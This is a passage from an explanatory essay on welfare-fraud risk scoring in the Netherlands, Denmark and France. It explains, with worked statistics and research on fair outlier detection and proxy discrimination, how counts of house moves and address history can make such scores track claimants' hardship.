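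Lighthouse Reports tested this input by making copies of the city's training data in which everyone had lived at their address for 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 days, then comparing the scores. The journalists chose exact values because each tree splits the data at an exact number, and a range such as 11 to 100 days could fall on both sides of a split. But five values can miss a jump between, say, 100 and 1,000 days. Lighthouse put its results for individual inputs on GitHub, and its written account mainly covers age, gender, language, parenthood and money.

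The journalists in that account did test other address inputs, by placing an imaginary migrant worker in different homes. His risk score was higher when he shared a home with three others in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70 per cent of residents have a migrant background, and lower when he lived alone in a district with fewer migrants. The test is evidence about crowding and neighbourhood, not about moving. But people also share homes when they can't afford the rent alone.

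Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city piloted for a few months in 2023, had only 15 inputs, fewer than Rotterdam's model. One of them was a count of addresses. Smart Check was also easier to interpret because it was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a contribution for each input and adds them up. An analyst with the model file can therefore see how the score changes between one address and five.

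A claimant without the file would learn much less. The city's official public description of Smart Check, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, lists "information about home address" and "information on housing situation". An applicant could reasonably take this to mean that the city confirms where she lives, and would find it hard to guess that a program also counts her addresses. Agencies that want people to understand these systems should publish the feature itself, such as "number of addresses on file", not just the database it came from.

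### Scorecards and mismatched addresses

Dutch municipalities were scoring claimants long before Rotterdam trained its model. More than two decades ago, the national employment agency made available the *fraudescorekaart*, or fraud scorecard, a spreadsheet with a short program attached. The trade union FNV's report *Fraudescorekaart Meldpunt* counts 158 municipalities that used it from 2004 onwards. The scorecard gave points for factors such as education, working as a taxi driver and living in a "risk neighbourhood".

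According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, nobody outside the agencies validated the calculations, and many indicators were based on subjective interpretation instead of statistics. The scorecard was phased out nationally in 2020, although some municipalities kept using the same calculation in other software.

The scorecard produced separate scores for different kinds of fraud, two of which depend on where people live. Address fraud means deliberately registering somewhere other than one's real home. Cohabitation fraud means claiming as a single person while sharing a household. In 2022, FNV asked people on benefits to enter their details in a reconstruction of the scorecard and describe how their town had treated them. One respondent had lived with a girlfriend who moved into her own place but stayed in the relationship. Investigators arrived at eight in the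 morning, searched the home and counted the toothbrushes. Another respondent had a high cohabitation score and thought it was because an ex-husband lived a few doors down the street.

Only 165 people responded, all by choice, and they worked out their own scores years later and often guessed at the reasons. Their accounts can't be used to estimate how often the scorecard was wrong, but they illustrate how an ordinary separation can look like a false address to an investigator.

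Other Dutch systems have looked for contradictions between addresses. SyRI was a national system that linked data from many agencies until a court stopped it in 2020. The government kept SyRI's working risk models secret but gave some examples of indicators, which *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) repeats. One is that two people live together but report different addresses. They probably receive too much, because couples who live apart can claim more. Unlike a count of moves, this indicator is directly related to the amount of the benefit.

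Student grants offer a middle case. Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, so some have an incentive to register at a false address. The agency that pays the grants, DUO, scored them with a simple formula, which *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (2025) sets out:

risk score = *R*₁ × (*R*₂ + *R*₃).

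*R*₁ depended on the type of education, *R*₂ on the distance between the student's and parents' addresses, and *R*₃ on age, including the age at which the student registered away from home. A score of 80 or more put a student in the highest risk category. DUO had a sound reason to look at addresses, because the size of the grant depends on them. But multiplying by *R*₁ meant that two students of the same age, living the same distance from their parents, could get very different scores because they were in different types of education.

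### Years at one address, from loans to parole

Lenders used address history to judge risk long before benefit agencies did. In 1941, the American economist David Durand published a statistical study for the National Bureau of Economic Research comparing consumer instalment loans that had gone well with those that had gone badly. His experimental scoring formula raised a borrower's score for each year at their present address, up to ten years. Time at an address has been a standard question on loan applications ever since.

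Criminal justice risk tools also use address history. COMPAS, an American system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, uses a questionnaire that includes a question about how often a person has moved in the past 12 months. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which prison and probation staff use, has an item for three or more changes of address in a year. Virginia's pretrial risk instrument, which helps courts decide whom to release before trial, used to raise a defendant's risk score if they had lived at their current address for less than a year, but the revised version does not.

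Frequent moves are easier to justify as a model input in lending than in benefits. A lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay, and hardship is a direct cause of not repaying. If frequent moves reveal hardship, they are relevant to the lender's decision, however harsh the result for the borrower. A benefit agency wants to know whether it is paying claimants the right amount, and it already knows that many of them are in hardship, since that is usually why they qualify.

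*Using Machine Learning to Create an Early Warning System for Welfare Recipients* (2020) describes models that predict how long people will rely on income support, so that agencies can offer help early. The number of residential moves was among the most powerful predictors, along with fluctuating income and failure to complete means tests. The study did not look at fraud, but its result suggests that an agency that includes the number of moves in a fraud model is also including information about who will need long-term support.

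### The case for using moves

Agencies have a legitimate reason to track moves, because a move can change a claimant's rent and household, and therefore their entitlement. Suppose a tenant's benefit covers her full monthly rent of £700. She moves to a flat that costs £550 and doesn't report the new rent for six months, so the agency overpays her by £150 a month, or £900 in total. If she has moved in with a partner who earns a salary, the overpayment could be much larger, because she may no longer be entitled to anything.

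Frequent movers can be more likely to make mistakes even if they are as honest and careful as other people. Suppose every claimant has a 5 per cent chance of getting something wrong after each move. Ruth, who moved four times, then has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, chance of making at least one mistake, compared with 5 per cent for an equally careful person who moved once. A model trained on perfectly fair data could therefore correctly give moves a positive weight.

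People who move often also appear to be harder to keep track of. Dutch residents must by law report a change of address, but groups who move a lot, such as foreign workers and students, are especially likely not to, according to *Kwaliteitsverbetering van de GBA in de praktijk* (2013), which the government IT organisation ICTU wrote for the interior ministry. Some people don't report a move because they are careless, and others because they hope to avoid taxes and fines or to obtain a benefit they aren't due. Since all public bodies use the same population register, a false address can mislead many agencies at once. The Government of the Netherlands' *Address fraud* puts the cost of such fraud at millions of euros a year.

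For the ICTU project, 51 municipalities checked who was really living at 5,399 addresses. Nationally, the project estimated that the register was fully correct for 95 per cent of addresses, so a random visit would find an error about one time in twenty. Visits based on a specific warning sign mostly did much better:

| Reason for the visit | Addresses with a wrong registration |
|---|---|
| Someone uses the address only for post | 50.6% |
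| Nobody is registered there | 45.7% |
| Police found that a registered person did not live there | 32.8% |
| Too many people appear to live there | 17.3% |
| DUO's risk model lightly suspected a student there | 14.6% |
| A resident had left for an unknown destination | 13.3% |
| The owner died more than five years ago | 4.2% |

The top figure may be too high, because some municipalities may have visited suspicious postal addresses instead of a random selection. Still, address data can help an agency find errors in a register. The strongest signs in the table are contradictions, such as a house that is empty on paper while people live in it, and none of them is a count of moves. A wrong registration also does not by itself mean an overpayment, and many of the people whom the municipalities found to be wrongly registered may have received what they were due.

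Agencies also say that early checks protect claimants. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to find changes quickly so that residents would not be overpaid or underpaid for long, and that delay makes the outcome more unpleasant for them. Early detection does reduce debt; if the agency had noticed the £550 rent after one month, the tenant would owe £150 instead of £900. Toeslagen likewise described its model as a way to protect claimants from errors, and it checked claims before paying them. But these checks can harm people whose claims are correct, because a family still has to pay the landlord while its rent benefit is stopped for a check.

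The argument supports a prompt check after a change of address better than it supports a score that rises with every move. Ruth's agency could ask her for the new lease each time she moves and correct the payment within weeks. Once it has, her earlier moves give little further reason to expect an overpayment today. They may still matter if she reported her new address but not her new rent, or if nobody checked at the time. An agency that relies on this argument should therefore count the moves it hasn't checked and give less weight to old ones.

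Toeslagen briefly had an indicator much closer to the agencies' own argument. In 2015, the childcare model included the difference between the number of moves a claimant had declared and the number in the population register. Late registration can innocently cause such a difference, but the difference at least indicates an error in one of the two records. A tenant who had moved four times and reported every move would have scored zero.

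## How an outlier score singles out frequent movers

Toeslagen and Rotterdam trained their models on past cases in which staff had recorded whether a claim was wrong. An anomaly detector in the strict sense doesn't need such cases, which suits an agency that has few. It also avoids one problem with old case files, that they mostly cover people investigators chose to look at.

Davidson and Ravi's *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (2020) starts from the statistician Douglas Hawkins's definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates so much from others as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". Most people move once or not at all in three years, so Ruth's four moves may well have a different mechanism behind them. But that mechanism could be a landlord selling the house, and an outlier score can't distinguish a house sale from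 fraud.

### Distance from the average

The simplest outlier score is a record's distance from the mean, in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. Suppose 900 of an agency's 1,000 claimants have secure housing and moved an average of 0.5 times in the past three years, while the other 100 have insecure housing and moved an average of 3 times. Within each group, the number of moves follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate.

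The mean for all 1,000 is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 3) = 0.75 moves. The variance has two parts. Variation within the groups contributes 0.75, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. The gap between the group means contributes (0.9 × 0.25²) + (0.1 × 2.25²) = 0.56. The total is 1.31, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 1.15.

A common cut-off is two standard deviations above the mean, here about 3.05 moves, so the agency flags everyone with four or more. Ruth's z is 2.8, so she is flagged. The Poisson formula gives a person in insecure housing a 35 per cent chance of four or more moves, compared with 0.18 per cent for a person in secure housing. Suppose that 4 per cent of the claims in each group are wrong, for reasons unrelated to moving.

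| | Secure housing | Insecure housing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Flagged claimants | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Expected wrong claims among those flagged | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The hit rate is 4 per cent, the same as the agency would expect from choosing 37 people at random. But a random selection would include about four people in insecure housing, while the flagged list includes 35, or about 95 per cent of those flagged. Among people whose claims are correct, the agency flags those in insecure housing about 200 times as often as those in secure housing.

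These assumptions are as unfavourable to the detector as they could reasonably be. If each move instead carried a 5 per cent chance of a mistake, as in the earlier calculation about Ruth, about 36 of the 1,000 claims would be wrong, including 8 of the 37 flagged. The hit rate would be 22 per cent, six times the base rate, which would make the detector quite useful.

The flagged list contains the same 37 people in both cases, with the same scores, because their moves are the same. The agency therefore could not tell from the scores which case it was in. It could find out only by investigating some flagged claims and comparing them with claims picked at random.

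A person's score also depends on how many others are in the same position. If 400 of the 1,000 claimants had insecure housing, the mean would rise to 1.5, the standard deviation to 1.73 and the cut-off to almost five moves. The agency would no longer flag Ruth, and it would flag 18 per cent of the people in insecure housing instead of 35 per cent, although they moved as often as before.

### Random cuts, neighbours and bad copies

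Most detectors combine many features, and they define "unusual" in different ways. An isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008, measures how quickly random cuts separate a record from the rest. The program takes a sample of records, picks a feature at random and cuts the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values. It keeps cutting each part in the same way until every record is alone or it reaches a set limit. The result is a tree, and the number of cuts needed to isolate a record is its path length. The program grows many trees and calculates

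score = 2^(−*h* / *c*(*n*)),

where *h* is the record's average path length, *n* is the sample size and *c*(*n*) is the average path length expected for a sample of that size. For 256 records, *c* is about 10.2. A record that takes 10.2 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 cuts scores 0.76.

Frequent movers tend to score high because the position of each cut depends on the range of values, not on how many people have each value. If the moves in a sample run from 0 to 8, a first cut on that feature has a five-in-eight chance of falling above 3, where fewer than 4 per cent of the claimants are. A few such cuts leave each frequent mover nearly alone, while hundreds of people with no moves or one are still together. The effect weakens if frequent movers are ordinary in most other respects, since many cuts will then fall on features that don't separate them. Members of a tight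 group also score somewhat lower, because even if one cut separates the group from everyone else, it takes more cuts to separate them from one another.

The local outlier factor compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The designer chooses a number *k*, and the program finds each record's *k* nearest neighbours and their average distance. (The distance to a neighbour never counts as less than that neighbour's distance to its own *k*th nearest neighbour, which keeps near-duplicates from distorting the result.) Density is 1 divided by the average distance, and

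local outlier factor = average density of the neighbours / density of the record.

A score near 1 is ordinary. If a claimant's nearest neighbours are 6 units away on average, and those neighbours are on average 2 units from their own nearest neighbours, the claimant scores 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Members of a small, scattered group often score high, because many of their nearest neighbours belong to the crowded majority.

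An outlier score can miss a tight minority cluster. Suppose 30 women in a refuge have almost identical records, with several recent moves, one room and no earnings. If *k* is 20, each woman's 20 nearest neighbours are all in the refuge, and she scores about 1. If *k* is 50, at least 21 of her neighbours must come from outside, where records are far from hers but close to one another, and her score rises. The choice of *k*, a technical setting that caseworkers are unlikely to know about, could therefore determine whether the agency investigates the refuge.

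An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, use the squared error of the copy as the outlier score:

score = ‖x − G(x)‖²,

where x is the record and G(x) the copy. If the network receives 4 moves, 1 adult and 2 rooms, and returns 1.5 moves, 1 adult and 2.5 rooms, the score is 2.5² + 0² + 0.5² = 6.5, nearly all of it from the moves. In practice, designers first rescale the features to make their units comparable.

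Training reduces the total error over all records. A group that makes up a tenth of the records has limited influence on that total, so the network mainly learns the majority's patterns and copies the smaller group's records badly, especially if its members vary widely. A small group with a simple, regular pattern is easier to copy. A larger network could learn both groups' patterns, but one that is too large will copy everything well, including the fraudulent claims.

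### Experiments on small and varied groups

Davidson and Ravi tried to describe the people on a detector's list using only protected characteristics, such as sex, race and marital status. In their example of eight people, the detector flags both married men and both unmarried women, but not the two unmarried men or the two married women. Half of those flagged are women and half are married, just as in the whole group, so checking each characteristic separately doesn't reveal the pattern. A benefit agency that checked its list by sex and then by family status could similarly miss a concentration of single mothers.

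They then ran five types of detector on census data and searched 36 yes-or-no characteristics for a combination that covered everyone flagged and as few other people as possible. The fewer unflagged people the combination has to cover, the more closely the flags follow protected characteristics. The number of unflagged people covered, divided by the number flagged, was 0.41 for a detector based on distance, 0.53 for the local outlier factor and 0.63 for a detector based on graphs, which came out as the fairest of the five. A second test, which let the search ignore some of the flagged people, ranked the detectors in the same order.

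These numbers are hard to interpret. Davidson and Ravi also ran the search on eight standard data sets, mainly to test its speed, and the result was "unfair" every time, even for a data set about types of glass. Outliers are selected because they differ from other records, so a search through enough combinations will usually find one that sets them apart. Davidson and Ravi accept that a human expert must decide whether a description amounts to real unfairness.

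Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, used artificial data to find out why detectors treat groups differently. They created two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true outliers, either 5 or 10 per cent. Each person had 15 features: five that differed between the groups but were unrelated to risk, five that indicated risk and five that were noise. They then changed one group, left the other alone and compared how the detectors flagged the two. They used the best settings for each detector every time, so that poor tuning would not explain the results.

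| Change to one group | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has fewer members | Flags the group less | Flags the group much more | Flags the group more |
| Its features vary more (scattered outliers) | More false positives | More false positives | More false positives |
| It splits into small subgroups (clustered outliers) | Flags the group far more | Slightly more false positives | Flags the group more |

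People in insecure housing may differ from other claimants in three ways. In the example of 1,000 claimants, they are few, and their number of moves has a variance of 3, compared with 0.5 for the others. They probably also form subgroups. A tenant whose landlord sold the property, a woman who fled a violent partner and a man who lost his flat after a hospital stay may have little in common except the number of times they moved.

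The local outlier factor flagged the shrunken group less because, as the group's ordinary members became sparser, its true outliers no longer stood out from them. The drop in flags did not mean the method had become more accurate. More of the flags then fell on the larger group, including on people who were not outliers.

When the researchers raised the risk-related features of everyone in one group by the same amount, the detectors' results hardly changed, provided the groups were already far apart on other features. A score based on simple distance from the overall mean would behave very differently, because a higher average pushes a group over the cut-off. Agencies therefore can't assume that a finding about one outlier method applies to another.

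Ding and colleagues conclude that unfair flags can have causes other than biased data, since groups can naturally differ in size, variety and structure. The example of 1,000 claimants supports this, because every move in it is correctly recorded. But their data was much simpler than an agency's, with bell-shaped distributions and one change at a time. The experiments show weaknesses in each method, but we can't use them to estimate how large the effects would be in a real benefit system.

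### Equal flag rates and their cost

FairOD is an autoencoder that tries to flag the same proportion of each group. Its training program minimises

*L* = *α* *L*(copying) + (1 − *α*) *L*(parity) + *γ* *L*(ranking),

where the designer sets the weights *α* and *γ*. The copying term is the ordinary error. The parity term penalises any correlation between people's scores and their group. The ranking term penalises changes to the order in which an ordinary autoencoder would rank people within each group. Without it, a program could equalise the flag rates by flagging true outliers in one group and random people in the other, a problem that fairness researchers call laziness.

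Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on two artificial data sets and four real ones covering incomes, credit, tweets and web advertisements. On average, it scored nine times better than an ordinary autoencoder on their measure of equal flag rates, and it found outliers about as accurately. But the accuracy result is weak evidence about benefits. In the income data, for instance, the "outliers" were people who earned more than $50,000.

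Equal flag rates would change who is on the list of 37 claimants. About 4 of them would have insecure housing and 33 would have secure housing. If wrong claims have nothing to do with moving, the agency would find as many as before, because the hit rate is 4 per cent either way. If each move carries a 5 per cent chance of a mistake, the agency would find about 5 wrong claims instead of 8. It would miss three more overpayments and spare 31 people in insecure housing an investigation, but it would investigate 31 more people in secure housing instead, and most of their claims would be correct too.

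Equal flag rates also don't make a useless detector useful. Shekhar and colleagues first require that a flagged record be more likely than a random one to be a true case, and they rely on experts to choose features that make this so. If wrong claims are unrelated to moving, a detector that counts moves fails this requirement, and a parity term would only spread the pointless investigations more evenly.

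FairOD is also hard to use in practice because it requires a group label for everyone during training, although not when it scores new people. Agencies usually record sex and age, but they seldom record insecure housing, and hardship varies by degree rather than dividing people into clear groups. An agency could define the group by the number of moves, but then it might as well leave moves out of the detector.

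Other corrections equalise different things. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020), by Deepak P and Savitha Sam Abraham, adapts the local outlier factor. Shekhar and colleagues object that this method must use each person's group when making a decision, which can be unlawful in fields such as housing and employment.

*Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (2021) measures fairness by the difference between the groups' average scores. This seems a poor choice for an agency that investigates only the highest scores, because two groups can have the same average while the more varied one has most of the highest scores. *Deep Clustering based Fair Outlier Detection* (2021) compares how accurate a detector is for each group, and how the groups are distributed among the likely outliers. To calculate the accuracy, an agency would need to know which claims were wrong, and agencies often use outlier methods because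 they don't know.

Ding and colleagues tested FairOD in their own experiments. It performed well when one group shrank, but when a group split into small subgroups, its members still had more false positives than the other group. The researchers suggest using a separate cut-off or a separate detector for each group. Both would again use a person's group when making decisions, and neither would help a subgroup that the agency hadn't thought to define.

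### Denmark's "Really Single" model

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), which pays Danish pensions and family benefits, is one of the few authorities documented as using outlier detection on claimants. Single parents and single pensioners can receive extra money, and UDK uses a model called "Really Single" to look for people who may not be single. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) lists the model as an unsupervised isolation forest. Elsewhere the report calls the method supervised, but the repeated splits it describes fit an isolation forest.

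The known inputs include income, marital status, the size of the home and its number of rooms, and how long the person has stayed in the area and the country. They don't include a count of moves. The closest input is length of stay, which has the same weakness as Rotterdam's measure of days at an address. A chart in UDK's documents shows the estimated contribution of each input to the scores. Housing and residence have considerable weight, including an input labelled "rel atypical resident score". UDK blacked out how it calculates that input.

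According to Amnesty International, one of the main principles behind UDK's models is the search for "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns, but the law doesn't clearly define either word. UDK officials gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, which would be a good reason to ask questions. But outlier scores have no natural cutoff between that household and one where a grandmother lives with her son's family. A 2022 Danish study that Amnesty cites found that 3 per cent of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 22 per cent of those from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan.

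The income input shows the link to hardship most clearly, because the model's designers deliberately made low income a reason for suspicion. According to UDK's documents, the input helps to find people whose monthly income is so small that they probably couldn't manage on it alone. Presumably, the designers reasoned that a hidden partner pays some of the bills. That will sometimes be true, but a single pensioner can also get by on very little, or with help from her children.

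Amnesty could not establish how often the model flags poor people, migrants or disabled people. *How We Did It*, an account by Amnesty's researchers for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that UDK gave them redacted documents but not the code or the data, and turned down a joint audit. UDK argued that the data was too sensitive and that details of the models would help fraudsters. When the researchers asked for the results by demographic group, UDK replied that it didn't hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrote its record of high-risk cases.

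The documents covered only four of as many as 60 models that UDK was using in 2019. Another model, which searches for unusual patterns of sick leave, also works without labels, but the documents were so heavily redacted that Amnesty could not list its inputs. Amnesty therefore argues against "Really Single" from the model's design, which is reasonable, but it did not measure whether the model discriminates.

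UDK reported that in 2023 it took 412 cases from the model, opened investigations into 292 of them, and recorded 135 cases in which it stopped or reduced a benefit. Amnesty concludes that 54 per cent of the investigations found nothing wrong. UDK had warned against this kind of calculation, because a case it opens in one year may end in the next.

Even on Amnesty's reading, about one in three of the 412 cases led to a change. That is much better than the 4 per cent in the invented example, and better than two of UDK's other checks, on undeclared moves abroad (7 per cent) and parental leave (15 per cent), both of which used supervised models. The comparison is rough because the benefits differ, but "Really Single" does seem to detect something relevant. This is unsurprising, since the make-up of a household directly affects whether someone is entitled to a single person's supplement.

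The one-in-three figure is hard to interpret without the rate among single claimants chosen at random, which UDK did not give. It also depends on how investigators decide who is single. Under UDK's guidelines, there are "no fixed boundaries for when a person is single or cohabiting", and two people can count as cohabiting without being a couple. With a definition that loose, investigators may be more likely to find cohabitation in households that already look odd to them. The model would then appear accurate partly because it flags the same kinds of households that investigators find odd.

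UDK rejected the finding that its models have built-in discriminatory structures, but gave Amnesty no detailed explanation. It also said that no algorithm makes a decision against a citizen, because a caseworker reviews each case first. Staff declined to open 120 of the 412 cases, which offers some support for this. But a caseworker can drop the case of a grandmother in a crowded flat only after the model has selected her because her household is unusual.

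## How a neutral feature comes to stand for hardship

The designers of Denmark's "Really Single" model chose low income as a reason for suspicion and wrote down why. A model can also learn to treat signs of low income as suspicious without anyone choosing this. Ruth's agency gave its program the number of moves but nothing about debts or insecure tenancies, so what the program learned about moves partly reflects hardship. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and a short formula gives its size.

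### Hardship inside the weight on moves

Suppose that only two things affect whether a claim is wrong. Each move adds 1 percentage point to the risk, because it can bring a new rent to report. Hardship adds 6 points, perhaps because people with irregular wages have more changes to report. Each extra move also goes with a rise of 0.2 in the chance that the person is in hardship. If the agency has data on moves but none on hardship, a model fitted to its cases will give each move this weight:

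estimated weight = own effect + (effect of hardship × link between moves and hardship)

= 1 + (6 × 0.2) = 2.2 points.

So 1.2 of the 2.2 points, or 55 per cent, come from hardship. The program displays only the total, and an official who reads "2.2" cannot tell how much of it comes from hardship.

Suppose a claimant who has secure housing and income and hasn't moved has a 3 per cent risk of an error. Suppose also that 10 per cent of people who haven't moved are in hardship, compared with 90 per cent of people who have moved four times.

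| Claimant | Actual risk of an error | Score without hardship data |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, no moves | 3% | 3.6% |
| Secure, four moves | 7% | 12.4% |
| In hardship, no moves | 9% | 3.6% |
| In hardship, four moves | 13% | 12.4% |

The scores are correct on average. Of people who have moved four times, 12.4 per cent have a wrong claim. But the score is 5.4 points too high for a secure person who moves often, and 5.4 points too low for a family stuck in a damp flat. If the agency bought data on hardship and added it to the model, the family's score would rise from 3.6 to 9 per cent. So anyone who objects to the 2.2 on behalf of the poor needs a reason beyond inaccuracy, because the more accurate model would give many poor people higher scores.

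The formula is exact only for a linear model fitted by least squares. Ruth's model and the French one are logistic, and in a logistic model leaving out hardship changes the other weights somewhat even if hardship is unrelated to the other features. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees had no single weight for the formula to describe. In both kinds of model, a neutral feature can still come to stand for hardship.

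Real agencies usually hold income data, which gives them some information about hardship. Suppose that, among people with the same income, each move is associated with a rise of only 0.1 in the chance of hardship. Adding income to the model would then cut the weight on moves from 2.2 to 1.6. The 0.6 above the "own effect" of 1 would reflect the debt and insecure housing that income doesn't capture. In practice, the "own effect" would also include the influence of other causes the agency has left out, such as a recent separation, because the formula adds a similar term for each one.

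The hardship term can also be negative. The Caf found that households with no income are less likely to misreport their income than households with a small one, since they have less to get wrong. If "hardship" meant having no income, and people with no income moved more than others, leaving hardship out of the model would lower the weight on moves.

### Rival definitions of proxy discrimination

In the extreme case, a feature has no effect of its own. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes an imaginary American bank that may not refuse loans because of marital status. Its model uses changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, and each explains half of the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status, the other two features explain nothing. Moves in the worked example are a milder case, because adding hardship cuts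 their weight from 2.2 to 1 rather than to zero.

Almost everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but Michael Tschantz's survey *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) found that they disagree about what it is. Some definitions rest on statistical association, some on cause and effect, and some on what the decision-maker intended. The definitions below were mostly written with traits like race and sex in mind, so applying them to Ruth means assuming for now that hardship deserves the same protection.

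Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search a program for any quantity that is closely associated with the protected trait (association) and that changes the output when its value changes (influence). The quantity need not be an input. A program might combine a count of addresses with household size and rent to produce a quantity that tracks hardship closely, even if none of the three does so alone. Moves in the worked example meet both conditions. The paper leaves it to a person to judge whether the use is justified, which is sensible because the two conditions don't reveal why the feature predicts errors.

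*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts from a diagram of causes. A proxy is something that the protected trait affects and that the designers think should not influence the prediction. Discrimination happens when the trait influences the prediction through the proxy. The Milwaukee research on forced moves supports an arrow from hardship to moves, and the model supplies the arrow from moves to the score, so Ruth's model would count as discriminatory under this definition. The paper also allows for a "resolving" variable, which the trait affects in a way people accept as fair. An agency could argue that moves are resolving because each one can change the rent. The diagram makes clear that the dispute is over whether moves are a proxy or a resolving variable, but it cannot settle which they are.

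The causal link from hardship to moves is less certain than one from sex or ethnicity would be. Moving costs money and can itself cause hardship. Illness can also cause both, in which case hardship need not lead to moves.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives a legal account of proxy discrimination. A neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group and be useful to the decision-maker at least partly *because of* its link with the protected trait. The 1.2 points are this kind of usefulness, which nobody needs to have intended or noticed.

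Fagan's test compares models. If two are equally accurate, the law should prefer the one with less total proxy power, meaning the one that relies less on stand-ins for the protected trait. A court would therefore ask whether the agency could find as many overpayments by using, say, the gap between declared and registered moves instead of moves themselves. If the less discriminatory model is also a little less accurate, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap proxy power and adjust the caps with experience. He would leave the search for better models to the people who sue, provided that they can get the data, which seems a heavy burden to put on benefit claimants.

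The definitions give different verdicts when the causes change, even if the agency's program and its scores look the same:

| Definition | Hardship causes moves and errors | Hardship causes moves but not errors | Illness causes hardship and moves; hardship causes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Yes, unless moves are "resolving" | Yes, unless moves are "resolving" | No |
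| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fagan | Only if an equally accurate model relies less on hardship | No | Only if an equally accurate model relies less on hardship |

In the middle column, moves predict errors only because they bring new rents and households. Datta and colleagues would still flag moves, since poor people move more and moves affect the score. Prince and Schwarcz would not, because the link with hardship doesn't help the agency predict errors. Their account is closest to the complaint people have about Ruth's score. But it is hard to apply, since an agency can't distinguish the first column from the middle one without data on hardship.

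Definitions of discrimination based on intent would mostly clear Ruth's agency, because a training program set the weight of 0.4. Fagan quotes the US Supreme Court's remark that "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". Wearing yarmulkes and being Jewish overlap so closely that a court can presume the motive. Nobody could presume a similar motive from the use of house moves, because plenty of financially comfortable people move too. But Fagan also asks how anyone can innocently keep a feature that conspicuously tracks a protected trait and does little for a lawful goal. An agency would have trouble answering if it had learned that more than half of a weight reflected hardship and kept it anyway.

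### What happens when an agency deletes the feature

Deleting the count of moves does not remove the hardship effect, because the formula then applies to whatever features remain. Suppose the agency keeps a feature for seasonal work, which has no effect of its own on errors. Seasonal workers have made 1.5 more moves on average than other claimants, and differ from them only in their moves and the hardship that goes with moving. Without the count of moves, the model gives seasonal work a weight of 1.5 × 2.2 = 3.3 points. That weight includes the whole effect of moving, with the hardship part, and it also applies to seasonal workers who have never moved.

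A real case in France looks similar. The Caf left information about claimants' addresses out of its 2026 model because nothing in the benefit rules would explain a link with overpayments. Yet its notes on the remaining features repeatedly mention housing. Having a student child raises a household's score, which the notes attribute to students' seasonal jobs, changes of status and frequent moves. Retired people get a lower score, partly because their housing is stable. For young people who neither work nor study, the notes list a house move among the changes a family might forget to report.

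These are officials' interpretations of the weights, and the notes don't measure how much of each weight comes from moving. Some of it may be legitimate, because a student leaving home can change the family's entitlement. That move matters directly, unlike Ruth's old addresses. The student feature is also only in the part of the model that covers payments from before France began filling in income declarations automatically, and the Caf expects to retire that part in March 2027. The feature for retired people is in both parts.

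Earlier versions of the French model used odder features. *Mémoire en réplique*, a court filing by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh for organisations that want the model stopped, lists the number of days on which a claimant had logged in to the website and the number of months since the last email. Ó Cobhthaigh objects that such features rest on little more than a possible correlation with overpayment. The agency had told the court that its variables were directly linked to the model's purpose. Someone without a computer, or someone anxious about a late payment, could plausibly have an unusual number of logins. The 2026 model excludes behavioural data of this kind.

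Deleting a protected trait has the same weakness. The French model has no variable for nationality or the claimant's sex. But *Mémoire en observations* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2026) cites an internal study by CNAF, the national fund that runs the Caf offices. Among households with the highest 5 per cent of scores, the study found an overrepresentation of lone parents, particularly women, and of couples with at least one foreign partner.

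Lone parents make up 40 to 43 per cent of the top 5 per cent of scores, depending on the version of the model, according to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of the fund's ethics advisers. The model does not add points for being a lone parent. In its variable for the work status of the claimant and partner, 98 per cent of lone parents fall into the reference category, which neither raises nor lowers a score. Their overrepresentation must therefore come from other features, such as the benefits they receive.

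The model is not necessarily wrong to flag lone parents more often than other claimants. A long-running overpayment turned up in 31 per cent of lone parents' files, compared with 18 per cent of all files. Lone parents accounted for 27 per cent of the long, large overpayments, which would make them about 16 per cent of claimant households. A ranking that predicts errors reasonably well will tend to give them a larger share of the top places than their share of claimants. A perfect ranking would include them roughly in line with their 27 per cent share of the errors. The model's figure is higher, probably because it is better at finding high-risk groups than at finding the wrong claims within them. An agency can remove a trait from a model and still get a list that includes many people with that trait.

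### Estimating with hardship, then averaging it out

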